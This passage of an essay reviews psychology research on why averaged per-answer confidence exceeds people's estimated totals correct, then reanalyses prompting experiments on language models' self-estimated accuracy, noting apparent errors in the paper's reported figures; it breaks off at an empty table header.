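The gap might also have come from the range of the scale, because a student could report any count from 0 to 50 but no confidence below 50%. If students suspected that some of their answers were more likely wrong than right, the scale would have forced their confidences up. The researchers therefore gave 47 students a scale that went down to 0% and told them to use the lower half whenever they wished, after choosing, that they had picked the other answer. They did so for only 1.1% of their answers, and one student accounted for much of that. Overestimation on the selected set was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale, and on the representative set it was 3.7 and 1.8, respectively. The full scale therefore made very little difference to confidence, and the counts were essentially the same with either scale.

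The last possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that people might have a single inner sense of how accurate they are and translate it into a higher number when asked for a confidence than when asked for a count. To test this, the researchers asked some students for a count after every 50 answers and others after every 10, 5 or 2. If the gap came from a fixed difference in translation, it should be the same at every length. The theory implies that the gap should shrink as the series gets shorter, because after only two answers people can still remember how confident they were in each and use those confidences as a cue to the number correct.

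The gap fell from 18.9 points with series of 50 to 6.9 points with series of 2 on the selected set, and from 15.7 to 3.3 points on the representative set. Series length had no significant effect on confidence or accuracy, so the change came mostly from people giving higher counts.

This is good evidence against a fixed difference in translation. It is weaker evidence for the authors' own explanation, because a count out of 2 differs from a count out of 50 in more than the ease of remembering. It has only three possible values, so a person who is 75% confident in each answer expects 1.5 correct but has to say 1 or 2. If the errors are independent, the chance that both answers are right is 56%, so the most likely count is 2, or 100%. A person who reports the most likely count will therefore often go above their averaged confidence in a very short series, which would narrow the gap even if they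 remembered none of their confidences. At lower confidences the same habit pushes the count down. With 60% confidence in each answer, for example, the most likely count is 1, or 50%. How much of the 12-point drop is due to this rounding depends on how the confidences were paired. Either way, the size of the gap depends heavily on the length of the series, so results from batches of two and batches of fifty shouldn't be treated as measures of the same thing.

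### Older experiments that fit, and one that doesn't

Psychologists had often found more overconfidence on hard questions than on easy ones. The theory's account of averaged confidence implies that the reverse can also happen. If overconfidence depends on how questions are selected, a hard set that nobody selected should produce less of it than an easier set full of misleading questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such a case in a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates, in which participants answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of upcoming basketball games. Experimenters could not have picked the games for their surprising results, because the games had not yet been played. Participants were less accurate about the games than on the general-knowledge questions, yet they were more overconfident on the general-knowledge questions.

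In a similar case, Dawes (1980) had people judge which of two successive tones was longer. They were almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer and very overconfident when the first was. The more recent tone is known to seem longer, so the trials with a longer first tone were in effect trick questions, although Dawes hadn't meant them to be. In an experiment by Keren (1988), people identified letters after a short or a long exposure. They got 63.5% and 77.2% right, and their overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either condition, even though one task was clearly harder.

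Keren also found considerable underconfidence when people had to locate a large gap in a broken ring, an easy visual task. The authors acknowledge that their theory can't account for this. They chose and interpreted all of these cases after the results were known, so the cases are weaker evidence than the predictions they tested in Konstanz. The cases also cover only the per-item side of the comparison, because none of them includes people's estimates of how many answers they got right.

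### Findings by other researchers

*Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) credits May, rather than the Konstanz group, with first noticing that the two estimates differ. In work from 1987 and 1988, May tested students on their knowledge of psychology. They got 72% of the answers right, their confidence averaged 81%, and their mean estimate of the percentage correct was 63%. The 18-point gap between average confidence and estimated percentage correct was about the same as in Konstanz, but both measures missed the students' actual accuracy by 9 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues write that in May's 1987 results the estimates of the percentage correct were closer to the truth than the confidences were, which doesn't fit these figures. The two accounts may refer to different parts of her work. The published figures support the existence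 of the gap, but neither measure was more accurate than the other.

In Allwood and Montgomery's experiment, also from 1987, participants answered 80 questions with an average confidence of 74% and got 61% right. They also rated how difficult each question would be for their peers, and these ratings averaged 57%. The peer ratings were closer to participants' own accuracy, at 4 points too low, than the confidences were, at 13 points too high. But they aren't direct frequency estimates, because participants rated each question separately instead of estimating a total for the batch, and they were judging other people's answers. The 17-point difference could come from thinking about peers instead of oneself, from thinking about many people instead of one case, or from both. Still, the experiment shows that people can produce a lower and more realistic figure while going question by question.

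According to Brenner and colleagues, later studies (including Sniezek, Paese and Switzer, 1990, and the Konstanz experiments) replicated May's pattern of confidences that are too high and frequency estimates that are too low. They add that the size of the shortfall in the frequency estimates varied considerably. One would expect this variation if the gap between confidences and frequency estimates is fairly stable and accuracy, which lies between them, depends on the questions, but also if the frequency estimates are rough guesses that have little to do with the questions.

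The gap also appears in physical tasks and in predictions made beforehand. In *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*, Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011) asked people to forecast their success at tossing rings, ping-pong balls or basketballs, both for individual tosses and as a total. People were more confident about the individual tosses than about the total, a difference that the researchers call an aggregation effect and that others had found in quizzes. Tossing involves no misleading questions, so it is harder to attribute the low totals to people's memory of trick questions. Stone and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that people base one judgment on the features of the individual case and the other on a general view of their own ability. In two of their three experiments, they eliminated the difference by manipulating the base rate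 (the usual rate of success) for the specific case, so the difference isn't a fixed feature of how people report the two judgments.

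## Experiments that dispute what the human gap shows

Stone and colleagues' explanation resembles an earlier one by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), they accepted that people estimate fewer correct answers in total than their confidence in each answer implies. But they attributed overconfidence to the way people judge a single case, not to the choice of questions, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had. They argued that people are persuaded by the arguments for an answer and pay too little attention to how often such arguments turn out to be wrong.

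### Strength of evidence and base rates

*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, included a draft of this work. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side it favors. They read the results of several series of spins and gave the probability that the coin favored heads. If both biases are equally likely at the start, the odds in favor of heads are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. Five heads and no tails therefore give the same odds as 19 heads and 14 tails, 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The students' median confidence was 92.5% after the five straight heads and 60% after the 33 mixed spins.

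Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how lopsided a sample is, from its weight, which is the sample's size. The two should have influenced the students' answers equally, but strength had nearly six times as much influence as weight. People who judge this way are overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

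Another 40 students also learned how common heads-favoring coins were. They used this base rate, but much less than they should have. When the odds were nine to one that a coin favored heads, a sample of five heads and five tails should have left the probability at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. When the odds were nine to one against, eight heads in ten spins should have raised the probability only to 55%, but the median answer was 80%.

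On a quiz, the arguments for an answer correspond to the sample, and a person's usual success rate on such questions is the base rate. Someone who usually gets 60% right may find a good argument for one answer and state 80% confidence. When the same person estimates their total number of correct answers, they have no single argument to weigh. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people then rely on the difficulty of the task, their own knowledge and their past experience with similar problems. In a footnote to the draft, Tversky and Griffin compare the result to a person who holds each of their beliefs but also thinks some of them are false.

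Griffin and Tversky found both overconfidence and underconfidence. A group of 111 students gave probabilities for 12 public events that would be settled within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. Their confidence averaged 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted how they themselves would answer an opinion poll later in the term. Their confidence averaged 81%, and they were right 87% of the time. Both groups used the same scale, so a general habit of stating high numbers can't explain the results. Griffin and Tversky attribute the underconfidence to people having a great deal of evidence about their own opinions and not giving it enough weight.

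Participants in these experiments made single judgments and never estimated a total. In *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same research grant, Tversky (1992) claims only that the account is "consistent with" the difference between confidences and frequency estimates. The account explains why a total should be lower when people are overconfident about the items, but not why the Konstanz students' totals were about 18 points too low on the city questions, where their averaged confidence was almost exactly right. If those students had ignored an accurate base rate when judging single answers, their totals would have been accurate. Their general view of their own ability must therefore have been wrong, at least for those questions.

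### Random questions and hard questions

Gigerenzer and colleagues, unlike their critics, expected no overconfidence on questions drawn at random from a domain, whether the questions were easy or hard. Griffin and Tversky drew random pairs of US states and asked people which state ranked higher on an attribute such as population. According to Brenner and colleagues, confidence on the population questions averaged 75% and accuracy was 68%. People were overconfident on every attribute, and more so on the harder ones.

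Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman of about 25 sets of results, all from randomly sampled questions. People were overconfident on all five sets where they got 65% or less right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident on all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by 5 points on average. Brenner and colleagues conclude that difficulty is the main cause of overconfidence and that random sampling has no additional effect.

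Part of the correlation between difficulty and overconfidence is arithmetic, as they acknowledge, because anything that lowers accuracy without changing confidence raises overconfidence. If a random draw happens to contain many surprising questions, even unbiased people will score badly and look overconfident, while an easy draw will make the same people look underconfident. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that people misjudge evidence.

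In the same summary, averaged confidence was close to accuracy over all the sets together, which favors Gigerenzer and colleagues. Their theory seems to have been wrong in predicting accurate confidence for every random set, but roughly right about the average over many sets. Averaged confidence may therefore still be a poor estimate of accuracy in one particular domain.

A practical objection to the theory is also that it isn't clear what a random sample of, say, political knowledge would be, because nobody has a list of all the possible questions. Brenner and colleagues therefore give more weight to forecasts of real events, where nobody selects the items for being misleading. They cite overconfidence among physicians diagnosing pneumonia, economists forecasting recessions and amateurs predicting the results of bridge contracts.

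### Frequencies and confidences from the same evidence

Brenner and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether the gap comes from people thinking about different evidence for each judgment or from the form of the answer. When people have the same evidence for both judgments, the gap should disappear under the first explanation and remain under the second.

First, 206 Stanford students rated themselves on three dimensions of personality, such as introvert or extrovert. They also answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences ("Do you enjoy gambling?") and chose between 28 pairs of occupations. Another 39 students then saw a personality profile and predicted the answers to all 78 items. Half predicted the choices of one randomly selected person with that profile and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each prediction was right. The other half predicted which answer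 most people with the profile had chosen and estimated the percentage who had chosen it, also from 50% to 100%.

The two groups gave practically the same numbers. The researchers compared the groups item by item at a threshold where chance alone should produce about eight significant differences in 78 comparisons. They found eight for one profile and ten for the other. Judgments averaged 72.1% and accuracy averaged 59.6%, so people were about as overconfident when estimating percentages as when stating probabilities. In a Tel Aviv replication with 86 participants and small changes in procedure, judgments averaged 76.9% and accuracy averaged 56.7%.

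A separate group had judged which answer to each item was more typical of each profile. Their judgments correlated strongly with the predictions, at 0.96 and 0.89 for the two profiles. The predictions correlated moderately with the answers people with those profiles had given, at 0.48 and 0.55. Other students, who saw no profile, guessed how the whole student body would answer, and their guesses correlated better with those same answers, at 0.61 and 0.75. The participants neglected base rates, as Griffin and Tversky described, and would have made better predictions by ignoring the profiles.

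This is strong evidence against the idea that asking for a frequency cures overconfidence. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment might have missed a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the 16 to 19 points found in Konstanz. The scale may have inflated the estimates somewhat, because a person who thinks opinion is evenly divided can only err upward on a scale that starts at 50%. But that applies equally to both groups, so it can't have hidden a difference between them.

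The experiment is weaker evidence about how people estimate their own total of correct answers, because the second group estimated a percentage for each item, always about other people, and nobody estimated how many of the 78 predictions were right. The absence of a difference is also consistent with Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory. In that theory, confidence and frequency estimates diverge because people draw on different reference classes, but here both groups had to think about people with the same profile. The result does contradict the simpler claim, which Brenner and colleagues quote from Gigerenzer's 1991 chapter, that overconfidence disappeared once experimenters stopped confusing single events with frequencies.

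### Errors in judging frequencies

Kahneman and Tversky attacked that claim more broadly, with experiments in which people misjudged frequencies. In one, people estimated how many seven-letter words on four pages of text would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the next-to-last letter. Every word in the first group is also in the second, so the first can't be larger. But words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, and the median estimate for them was nearly three times the estimate for the second group.

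They also reworked their best-known problem, which describes Linda, a single, outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Students imagined 1,000 women who fit the description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and another estimated how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. The median answer fell in the 13–20 range for bank tellers and was "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. A third group estimated both numbers, and 64% of them gave a figure for feminist bank tellers no higher than their figure for bank tellers.

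Asking for frequencies does help in some conditions. In an earlier study, Kahneman and Tversky asked people about a health survey of 100 men. Some people estimated the percentage who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these people, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Only 25% made this mistake when they estimated the number of men instead. Kahneman and Tversky think counting makes it easier to see that one group is part of another, as long as the person considers both groups together.

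Participants in these experiments didn't estimate their own accuracy, so the results don't show that the Konstanz totals were biased. They do remove a reason for trusting a total merely because it is a frequency. They also suggest that a total could be wrong because people estimate their number of correct answers by how easily clear successes come to mind, and so overlook correct answers that felt doubtful.

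The title of the disputed paper, "How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear", makes a stronger claim than its abstract, in which Gigerenzer writes that errors can be made to "disappear, reappear, or even invert". He answered Kahneman and Tversky in the same journal issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). According to their unsympathetic account, he reinterpreted the Linda problem and rejected comparisons between groups because no individual in such an experiment gives two inconsistent answers. He also objected that their theory didn't specify when people use which mental shortcut. They replied that a drug trial can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both, and that psychological principles can be useful without specifying exactly when they apply.

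The objection to comparing groups doesn't apply to the confidence-frequency gap in Konstanz, because each student gave both estimates. The complaint about vagueness is more relevant, because Griffin and Tversky's account predicts that estimated totals will often be lower than averaged confidence but gives no way to calculate how much lower.

Kahneman and Tversky were closer to Gigerenzer on the psychology of the gap than the tone of their debate suggests. They wrote that they had long distinguished an "inside view", in which a person considers the details of the case at hand, from an "outside view", in which the person treats it as one of many similar cases. They expected the two views to produce different estimates and said that, as far as they could see, Gigerenzer agreed. They disagreed with him about whether a single confidence judgment can be called wrong.

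### Predictions about deadlines

Students often expect to finish an assignment sooner than they do, even when they know they are usually late. Thinking about ten projects together ought to help, because it should remind them how the last ten went. Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, Probability, and Prediction*, compared students' probability estimates for finishing individual projects on time with their estimates of how many in a set they would finish on time.

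Students who estimated frequencies and students who judged single cases gave similar answers, and both groups were too optimistic. When the same students did both, their frequency estimates were lower but still too high. Griffin and Buehler concluded that predictions about sets were generally no more accurate than predictions about single cases.

A person who has just given a project a high probability may take a follow-up question about the whole set as a cue to be more cautious. The students in Konstanz also estimated their totals after stating their confidences, so some of the gap there may depend on the same person having answered both questions. Such caution can't account for all of it, because it wouldn't explain why the gap was so much smaller for totals of two answers than for totals of 50.

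### Leaving out lucky guesses

Liberman (2004), in *Local and Global Judgments of Confidence*, proposed that people may estimate how many answers they got right by counting the ones they know, but forget that some of their guesses will also be right. This explanation doesn't rely on base rates or memories of earlier tests.

Suppose a test has N questions with m options each, and a person knows k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. Each guess has a 1/m chance of being right, so the expected number correct is:

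E = k + (N − k)/m

A person who knows k of N answers and guesses the rest from m options underestimates their expected score by (N − k)/m if they report only k. With 50 questions, two options and 20 known answers, the expected score is 20 + 30/2 = 35, or 70%, so a report of 20, or 40%, is 30 percentage points too low. With four options, the expected score is 20 + 30/4 = 27.5, or 55%, and the same report is 15 percentage points too low.

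The difference between two-option and four-option questions is larger when people have the same expected score. With four options, a person with an expected score of 35 out of 50 knows 30 answers and, on average, guesses 5 of the other 20 correctly. If this person reports only the 30 known answers, the estimate is 10 percentage points too low, compared with 30 points for two options. With open-ended questions, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, there should be hardly any underestimation.

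The Konstanz questions had two options, the format in which the mistake of leaving out lucky guesses lowers a frequency estimate most. A person with an averaged confidence of c expects to get a share c of the answers right. If each answer is either known or a coin toss, the share known is 2c − 1 and the share of lucky guesses is 1 − c. Leaving out all the lucky guesses would therefore produce a gap of 1 − c. The table compares that with the students' actual gaps, in percentage points.

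| Konstanz question set | Averaged confidence | Gap if people left out all lucky guesses | Actual gap | Actual gap as a share of the possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.2 | 49% |
| Experiment 1, representative | 70.8 | 29.2 | 17.6 | 60% |
| Experiment 2, selected | 71.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 66% |
| Experiment 2, representative | 79.2 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 75% |

If the students forgot to count between half and three-quarters of their lucky guesses, that could account for their whole gap. It would also explain why some of them estimated fewer correct answers than blind guessing would give. May's older results fit this explanation even better if her questions also had two options. Her students' averaged confidence of 81% would then imply that they thought they knew 62% of the answers and were guessing the rest, and their mean estimate of the percentage correct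 was 63%.

The calculation shows that the mistake is large enough to explain the gaps, but not that people made it. It also treats every partly confident answer as a mixture of knowledge and coin tosses, so an answer with 75% confidence counts as half known. People may not think of such answers as guesses. If they leave out only the answers they marked as 50% certain, each omission widens the gap by half a question, so they would have to mark 31% to 38% of all their answers that way to produce the gaps in the table.

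Two results are hard to explain by lucky guesses alone. In Stone and colleagues' experiments, people also gave lower totals for tossing rings and balls, where there are no options to guess among. And the Konstanz gap was much smaller for short series than for long ones. For lucky guesses to explain that difference, people would have to forget their guesses in a long series but remember them in a short one. They may well do so, but then memory is part of the explanation too.

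Under Liberman's explanation, a student who says "25 out of 50" on a two-option test may mean that they knew 25 answers, not that they expect to score 25. Guessing on the other 25 would bring their expected score to 37.5. But adding half of the remainder to every total would overcorrect. In Experiment 1, it would raise the average estimate on the selected set from 50.5% to about 75%, above both the students' accuracy (52.9%) and their averaged confidence (66.7%). Most of them must already have been allowing for some correct guesses.

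### How people build a total

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that people estimate how many answers they got right in a long series from their results on earlier tests. Griffin and Tversky had a similar view, while Liberman proposed that people base the estimate on the answers they have just given. One way to test these views against each other is to see whether the estimated total changes with a person's confidence in the items.

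Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming Global Estimates of Self-Performance from Local Confidence*, had people alternate between two simple visual tasks in short blocks. The tasks differed in difficulty and in whether people got right-or-wrong feedback after each answer. At the end of a block, people chose which task should count toward a bonus and rated how well they had done on each.

People could tell the easier task from the harder one even without feedback, so they were not relying only on a fixed opinion of themselves. Their confidence in individual answers helped predict their overall ratings, even after accounting for their accuracy and speed. But they rated their performance lower without feedback, although they did equally well with and without it.

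So people use their confidence on individual items to form an overall estimate, and that estimate can still be too low. The tasks were new to the participants and the blocks were short, which probably made recent confidence more useful than memories of earlier tests. The experiment also compared ratings between tasks rather than comparing an estimated total with mean confidence, so it didn't measure the gap.

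How well people can use item confidences to estimate a total presumably depends on how many they remember. Treadwell and Nelson (1996) examined this question in *Availability of Information and the Aggregation of Confidence in Prior Decisions*. The Konstanz results support the idea that memory matters, since short series and seeing the confidence scale both brought the students' frequency estimates closer to their averaged confidence. These results suggest that people combine what they remember of the items with a rougher idea of how they usually do, and rely more on the rough idea as the series gets longer.

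### When the lower figure is closer

Critics mostly accept that people who have rated their confidence in a long series of their own answers then estimate a lower total correct than those ratings imply. The gap is much less reliable when the series is short, when different people give the ratings and the estimate, or when both questions direct people to the same evidence.

The direct frequency estimate, which is the lower figure, is closer to actual accuracy if averaged confidence is too high by more than half the gap between the two. Otherwise, averaged confidence is closer. The table applies this rule to the results from Konstanz and to May's, in percentage points.

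| Question set | Overestimation by averaged confidence | Half the gap | Closer to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 13.8 | 8.1 | Direct estimate |
| Experiment 1, representative | −0.9 | 8.8 | Averaged confidence |
| Experiment 2, selected | 14.2 | 9.5 | Direct estimate |
| Experiment 2, representative | 4.7 | 7.9 | Averaged confidence |
| May's psychology questions | 9 | 9 | Neither |

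Half the gap was between 8 and 9.5 points every time. Which measure won depended on how overconfident people were about the items, and that varied with the questions.

Moderate overconfidence isn't enough to make the direct estimate more accurate than averaged confidence. On Griffin and Tversky's randomly drawn population questions, averaged confidence was 7 points too high. If the gap between the two measures was as large there as in Konstanz, the direct estimates were 9 to 12 points too low. Overconfidence also averaged 7 points on the hard random sets in Juslin, Olsson and Björkman's summary, so with the same gap, the direct estimate would be less accurate on a typical hard set too.

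The direct estimate can also be more accurate without trick questions. On the 12 public events, which nobody could have chosen for their surprising outcomes, the Stanford students' averaged confidence was 15 points too high. A direct estimate 16 to 19 points below that average would have been only 1 to 4 points too low.

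## Prompting experiments on language models

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two estimates in language models, giving science questions in groups of ten to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For most of the models, averaged confidence was within a few points of the model's estimate, given after answering, of how many answers were correct. This gap was much smaller than the Konstanz students' gap. The estimates usually fell further when a prompt asked for the count without asking for answers. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI released the three models between February and May 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

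### Ten-question quizzes for people

The format comes from an experiment on people. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10 before each quiz, and again after answering it but before seeing the correct answers. Moore and Healy multiplied each score by its probability and added the results to get the expected score, which avoids the ambiguity of whether a single estimate is a mean, median or mode.

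On the easy quizzes, participants got 8.9 questions right on average and, after answering, expected 8.6. On the medium quizzes both figures were 5.9. On the hard quizzes they got 0.7 right and expected 1.5. Moore and Healy explain the pattern by supposing that people combine what they expected beforehand with an imperfect impression of how the quiz went:

expected score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

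The weight w, which is between 0 and 1, is larger when the impression is less reliable. With a weight of 0.25, someone who expected to score 5 will estimate 8 if their impression is 9, and 2 if their impression is 1. Estimates are therefore too low after easy quizzes and too high after hard ones. If w were close to 1, the person would give nearly the same estimate for every quiz.

Moore and Healy deliberately asked about totals because, they argue, high confidence in a single answer doesn't distinguish overestimating one's performance from being too certain of one's estimate. They didn't collect per-item confidences, so their experiment can't show whether participants had a confidence-frequency gap.

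### Three prompts and an empty cell

Xu and colleagues used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, one each for physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who had or were studying for a PhD. The paper lists 1,650 questions, but its printed percentages are consistent with a total of 1,430, or 143 batches of ten. Expert biology appears to have had only seven batches.

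The ordinary per-item prompt, which the paper calls "vanilla", and the quiz prompt both require answers, so comparing them is the closest test of the effect of format. The quiz and answer-free prompts both require a count of correct answers, so comparing them tests the effect of answering. In the answer-free condition, a separate prompt collects the answers. The paper does not test per-item confidence without answers.

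In both usable comparisons, the prompts differ in more than one way. With the quiz prompt, the model estimates how many questions "were answered correctly", while with the answer-free prompt it estimates how many "you can answer correctly" and is told not to explain. The vanilla prompt refers to a single question, so some of the difference between vanilla and quiz may come from the model seeing the questions together. Each prompt was also tried in only one wording, and the paper gives no margins of error.

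### Recomputing the average errors

Xu and colleagues compare the methods by ECE. Averaging the nine sets gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Mean ECE over nine sets | Vanilla | Quiz | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper prints the same averages for Llama but appears to have swapped the averages for Claude and GPT-4o. For every method it tried on both models, the average printed for GPT-4o matches Claude's nine results, and vice versa. The text repeats the mistake, reporting that the answer-free method cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% relative to vanilla. That is Claude's reduction, from 33.2 to 13.8, while GPT-4o's results give about 43%. The error is larger for the comparison with the quiz prompt, where the reported reduction is 63.8% and GPT-4o's results give 26%.

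The conference proceedings version of Xu and colleagues' paper has the same swapped averages and the same 58.4%, and the proceedings' online record listed no correction as of March 2026. The mistake doesn't change which method did best, because the answer-free prompt had the lowest average ECE of the three methods for every model. But it makes GPT-4o, which improved least, appear to have improved most.

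Changing the format while still asking for answers had no consistent effect. The quiz prompt lowered ECE by 2 points for Llama and 5 for GPT-4o, but raised it by more than 5 for Claude. Dropping the request for answers lowered ECE for all three models, by 10 points for Llama, 25 for Claude and about 5 for GPT-4o.

### The gap in seven models

Xu and colleagues report all the estimates needed to measure the gap for only four further models from 2023 and 2024: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-90B. For GPT-4o, they report both counts but not the averaged confidence.

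The missing averaged confidences can be estimated by adding a model's accuracy and its ECE. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its averaged confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is exact. If it is underconfident at some levels, the sum is too high. For the four models with printed averages, the sum is within about one point of the true averaged confidence on every set except high school and college biology, which were easy enough for some underconfidence. The table leaves out those two sets and averages the other seven. Asterisks mark figures estimated this way. The gaps are computed before rounding.

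| Seven harder sets, % | Averaged confidence (vanilla) | Count after answering (quiz) | Gap | Answer-free count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3* | 81.3 | 8.0* | 75.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.0* | 81.0* | 4.1* | at most 65.6* | 50.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.8* | 91.9* | −4.1* | at most 59.5* | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.5 | 95.2 | 3.2 | 83.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5 | 82.3 | 0.2 | 70.0 | 38.1 |
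| Llama-3.2-90B | 86.5 | 85.3 | 1.1 | 79.1 | 51.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.0 | 87.4 | 1.7 | 79.5 | 42.6 |

The accuracy column comes from the prompt that asked only for answers. Accuracy under the other prompts was similar, except for Mixtral.

Six of the seven gaps are positive, as in people, but five of those six are about 4 points or less. The exception is Claude, whose count was higher than its averaged confidence. In Konstanz, the gap was 16 to 19 points for series of 50 answers and shrank for shorter series, so batches of ten should produce a smaller gap. With only one wording per format, gaps of 4 points in either direction could easily come from the wording, as Meyer and colleagues' results suggest.

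GPT-4o had a gap of about 16 points on expert physics, 14 on expert chemistry and 9 on expert biology, and none of the other six models had a similar gap on these sets. On these hardest questions, GPT-4o's gap was about as large as the students'. It was only about 4 points on college physics and slightly below zero on high school chemistry. GPT-4o was also the most accurate of the seven models, but one model isn't enough to show that more capable models develop a gap.

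For every model except GPT-4o, dropping the request for answers changed the estimate more than switching from confidences to a count did. Dropping the request lowered the count by about 6 points for GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-90B, 8 for Mixtral, 12 for Gemma and Llama-3-8B, at least 15 for Llama-3-70B, and at least 32 for Claude. Switching from confidences to a count raised Claude's estimate, but its answer-free count was still at least 28 points below its vanilla confidence. Comparing only those two figures could wrongly suggest that Claude resembles people.

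The answer-free count was also closer to accuracy than the other two estimates for all seven models on these sets. It still exceeded accuracy by about 14 points for GPT-4o and by 27 to 37 points for the four smaller or older models whose averages the paper prints in full.

Two entries for those four models look wrong. For Llama-3.2-90B on expert biology, the paper reports a quiz count of 93.3%, an accuracy of 47.1% and an ECE of 37.1. The ECE can't be smaller than the 46.2-point difference between the count and the accuracy. If the count should be 84.3%, the model's gap in the table rises from 1.1 to 2.4 points. Mixtral's quiz accuracy is also suspicious. On high school biology, it got 82.6% right with the vanilla prompt, 82.3% when it answered ten questions at once without estimating a total, and 25.2% with the quiz prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%. A fault in reading or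 marking the replies seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, so Mixtral's quiz results are weak evidence about which estimate is more accurate.

### Easy and hard questions

A lower estimate helps when a model would otherwise overestimate its score, as all of these models did on hard questions. Llama-3-70B got about a third of the expert physics questions right, and its ECE on them fell from 47.0 with the vanilla prompt to 16.7 with the answer-free prompt. Claude's ECE on the same questions fell from 55.6 to 16.7.

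The lower estimate can worsen calibration on easy questions. Llama-3-70B got 90% of the college biology questions right under both prompts, but its ECE rose from 1.4 with the vanilla prompt to 17.1 with the answer-free prompt. Overestimation can account for at most 10 points of that error because only 10% of the answers were wrong, so at least 7 points must come from underestimation. On the same questions, Claude's ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 4.0 to 3.6. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

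A user who knows that a batch is hard can therefore expect the answer-free count to be the better of the two, but a user who doesn't know needs an estimate that falls as difficulty rises. GPT-4o's answer-free count fell fairly closely with its accuracy. Between college biology and expert chemistry, the model's accuracy fell by 57 points and its answer-free count by 46, or about 8 points for every 10 points of accuracy. Its quiz count fell by only 5 points for every 10, and its averaged confidence by 1 to 3. Moore and Healy's participants, who also made their estimates after answering, lowered them by about 9 points for every 10 between the easy and hard quizzes. The comparison is rough, because the participants answered trivia instead of science questions and their hard quizzes were much harder.

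Other models hardly adjusted their counts. Llama-3.2-90B's answer-free count averaged exactly 80% on seven of the nine sets, while its accuracy on those seven ranged from 33% to 95%. Llama-3-70B's quiz count came to 80% on four sets. In Moore and Healy's formula, this is a weight close to 1 on the prior expectation. Such a count is accurate only if the model gets about eight out of ten right, and it gives the user almost no information about the batch. The average error can still fall if the constant is lower than the model's usual confidence, so an improvement in ECE doesn't show that a model has assessed the questions.

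The counts also changed when Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as a person of a given race, gender and age, which had nothing to do with the questions. Llama-3-70B and Claude gave answer-free counts below their accuracy for every group, although their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's counts stayed closer to its accuracy.

### Questions without options

Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 questions each from Natural Questions and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions without answer options. The table compares the estimates with GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent.

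| GPT-4o | Natural Questions, estimated | Achieved | SimpleQA, estimated | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 77.2 | 74 | 87 | 31 |
| Quiz | 78 | 74 | 78 | 36 |
| Answer-free | 75 | 74 | 25 | 36 |

On Natural Questions, the three estimates were within 3 points of one another and nearly right. On SimpleQA, the averaged confidence was 9 points above the quiz count, and both were more than 40 points too high. The answer-free count was 11 points too low and 53 points below the quiz count, the largest effect of answering in the study. Neglecting lucky guesses can't explain this gap, because these questions have no options to guess among.

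The paper reports an ECE of 6.0 for the answer-free count on SimpleQA, but if the count averaged 25% and accuracy was 36%, the ECE must be at least 11. One of the three figures is a misprint. An ECE of 11 would still be far better than the 42 for the quiz prompt and the 56 for the vanilla prompt. However, the result comes from ten batches and one model, and the contrast with Natural Questions shows how much it depends on the questions.

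### Question order and batch size

Xu and colleagues reran the quiz and answer-free prompts on GPT-4o with the questions in random order. Averaged over the nine sets, the quiz count went from 85.1% to 84.8% and the answer-free count from 80.1% to 80.0%. Results for individual sets changed by up to 5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much a single set's result can vary by chance.

They also reduced the batches from ten questions to five, and report no substantial difference. Their figures suggest otherwise for the quiz prompt:

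| GPT-4o, nine sets | Quiz count | Quiz ECE | Answer-free count | Answer-free ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
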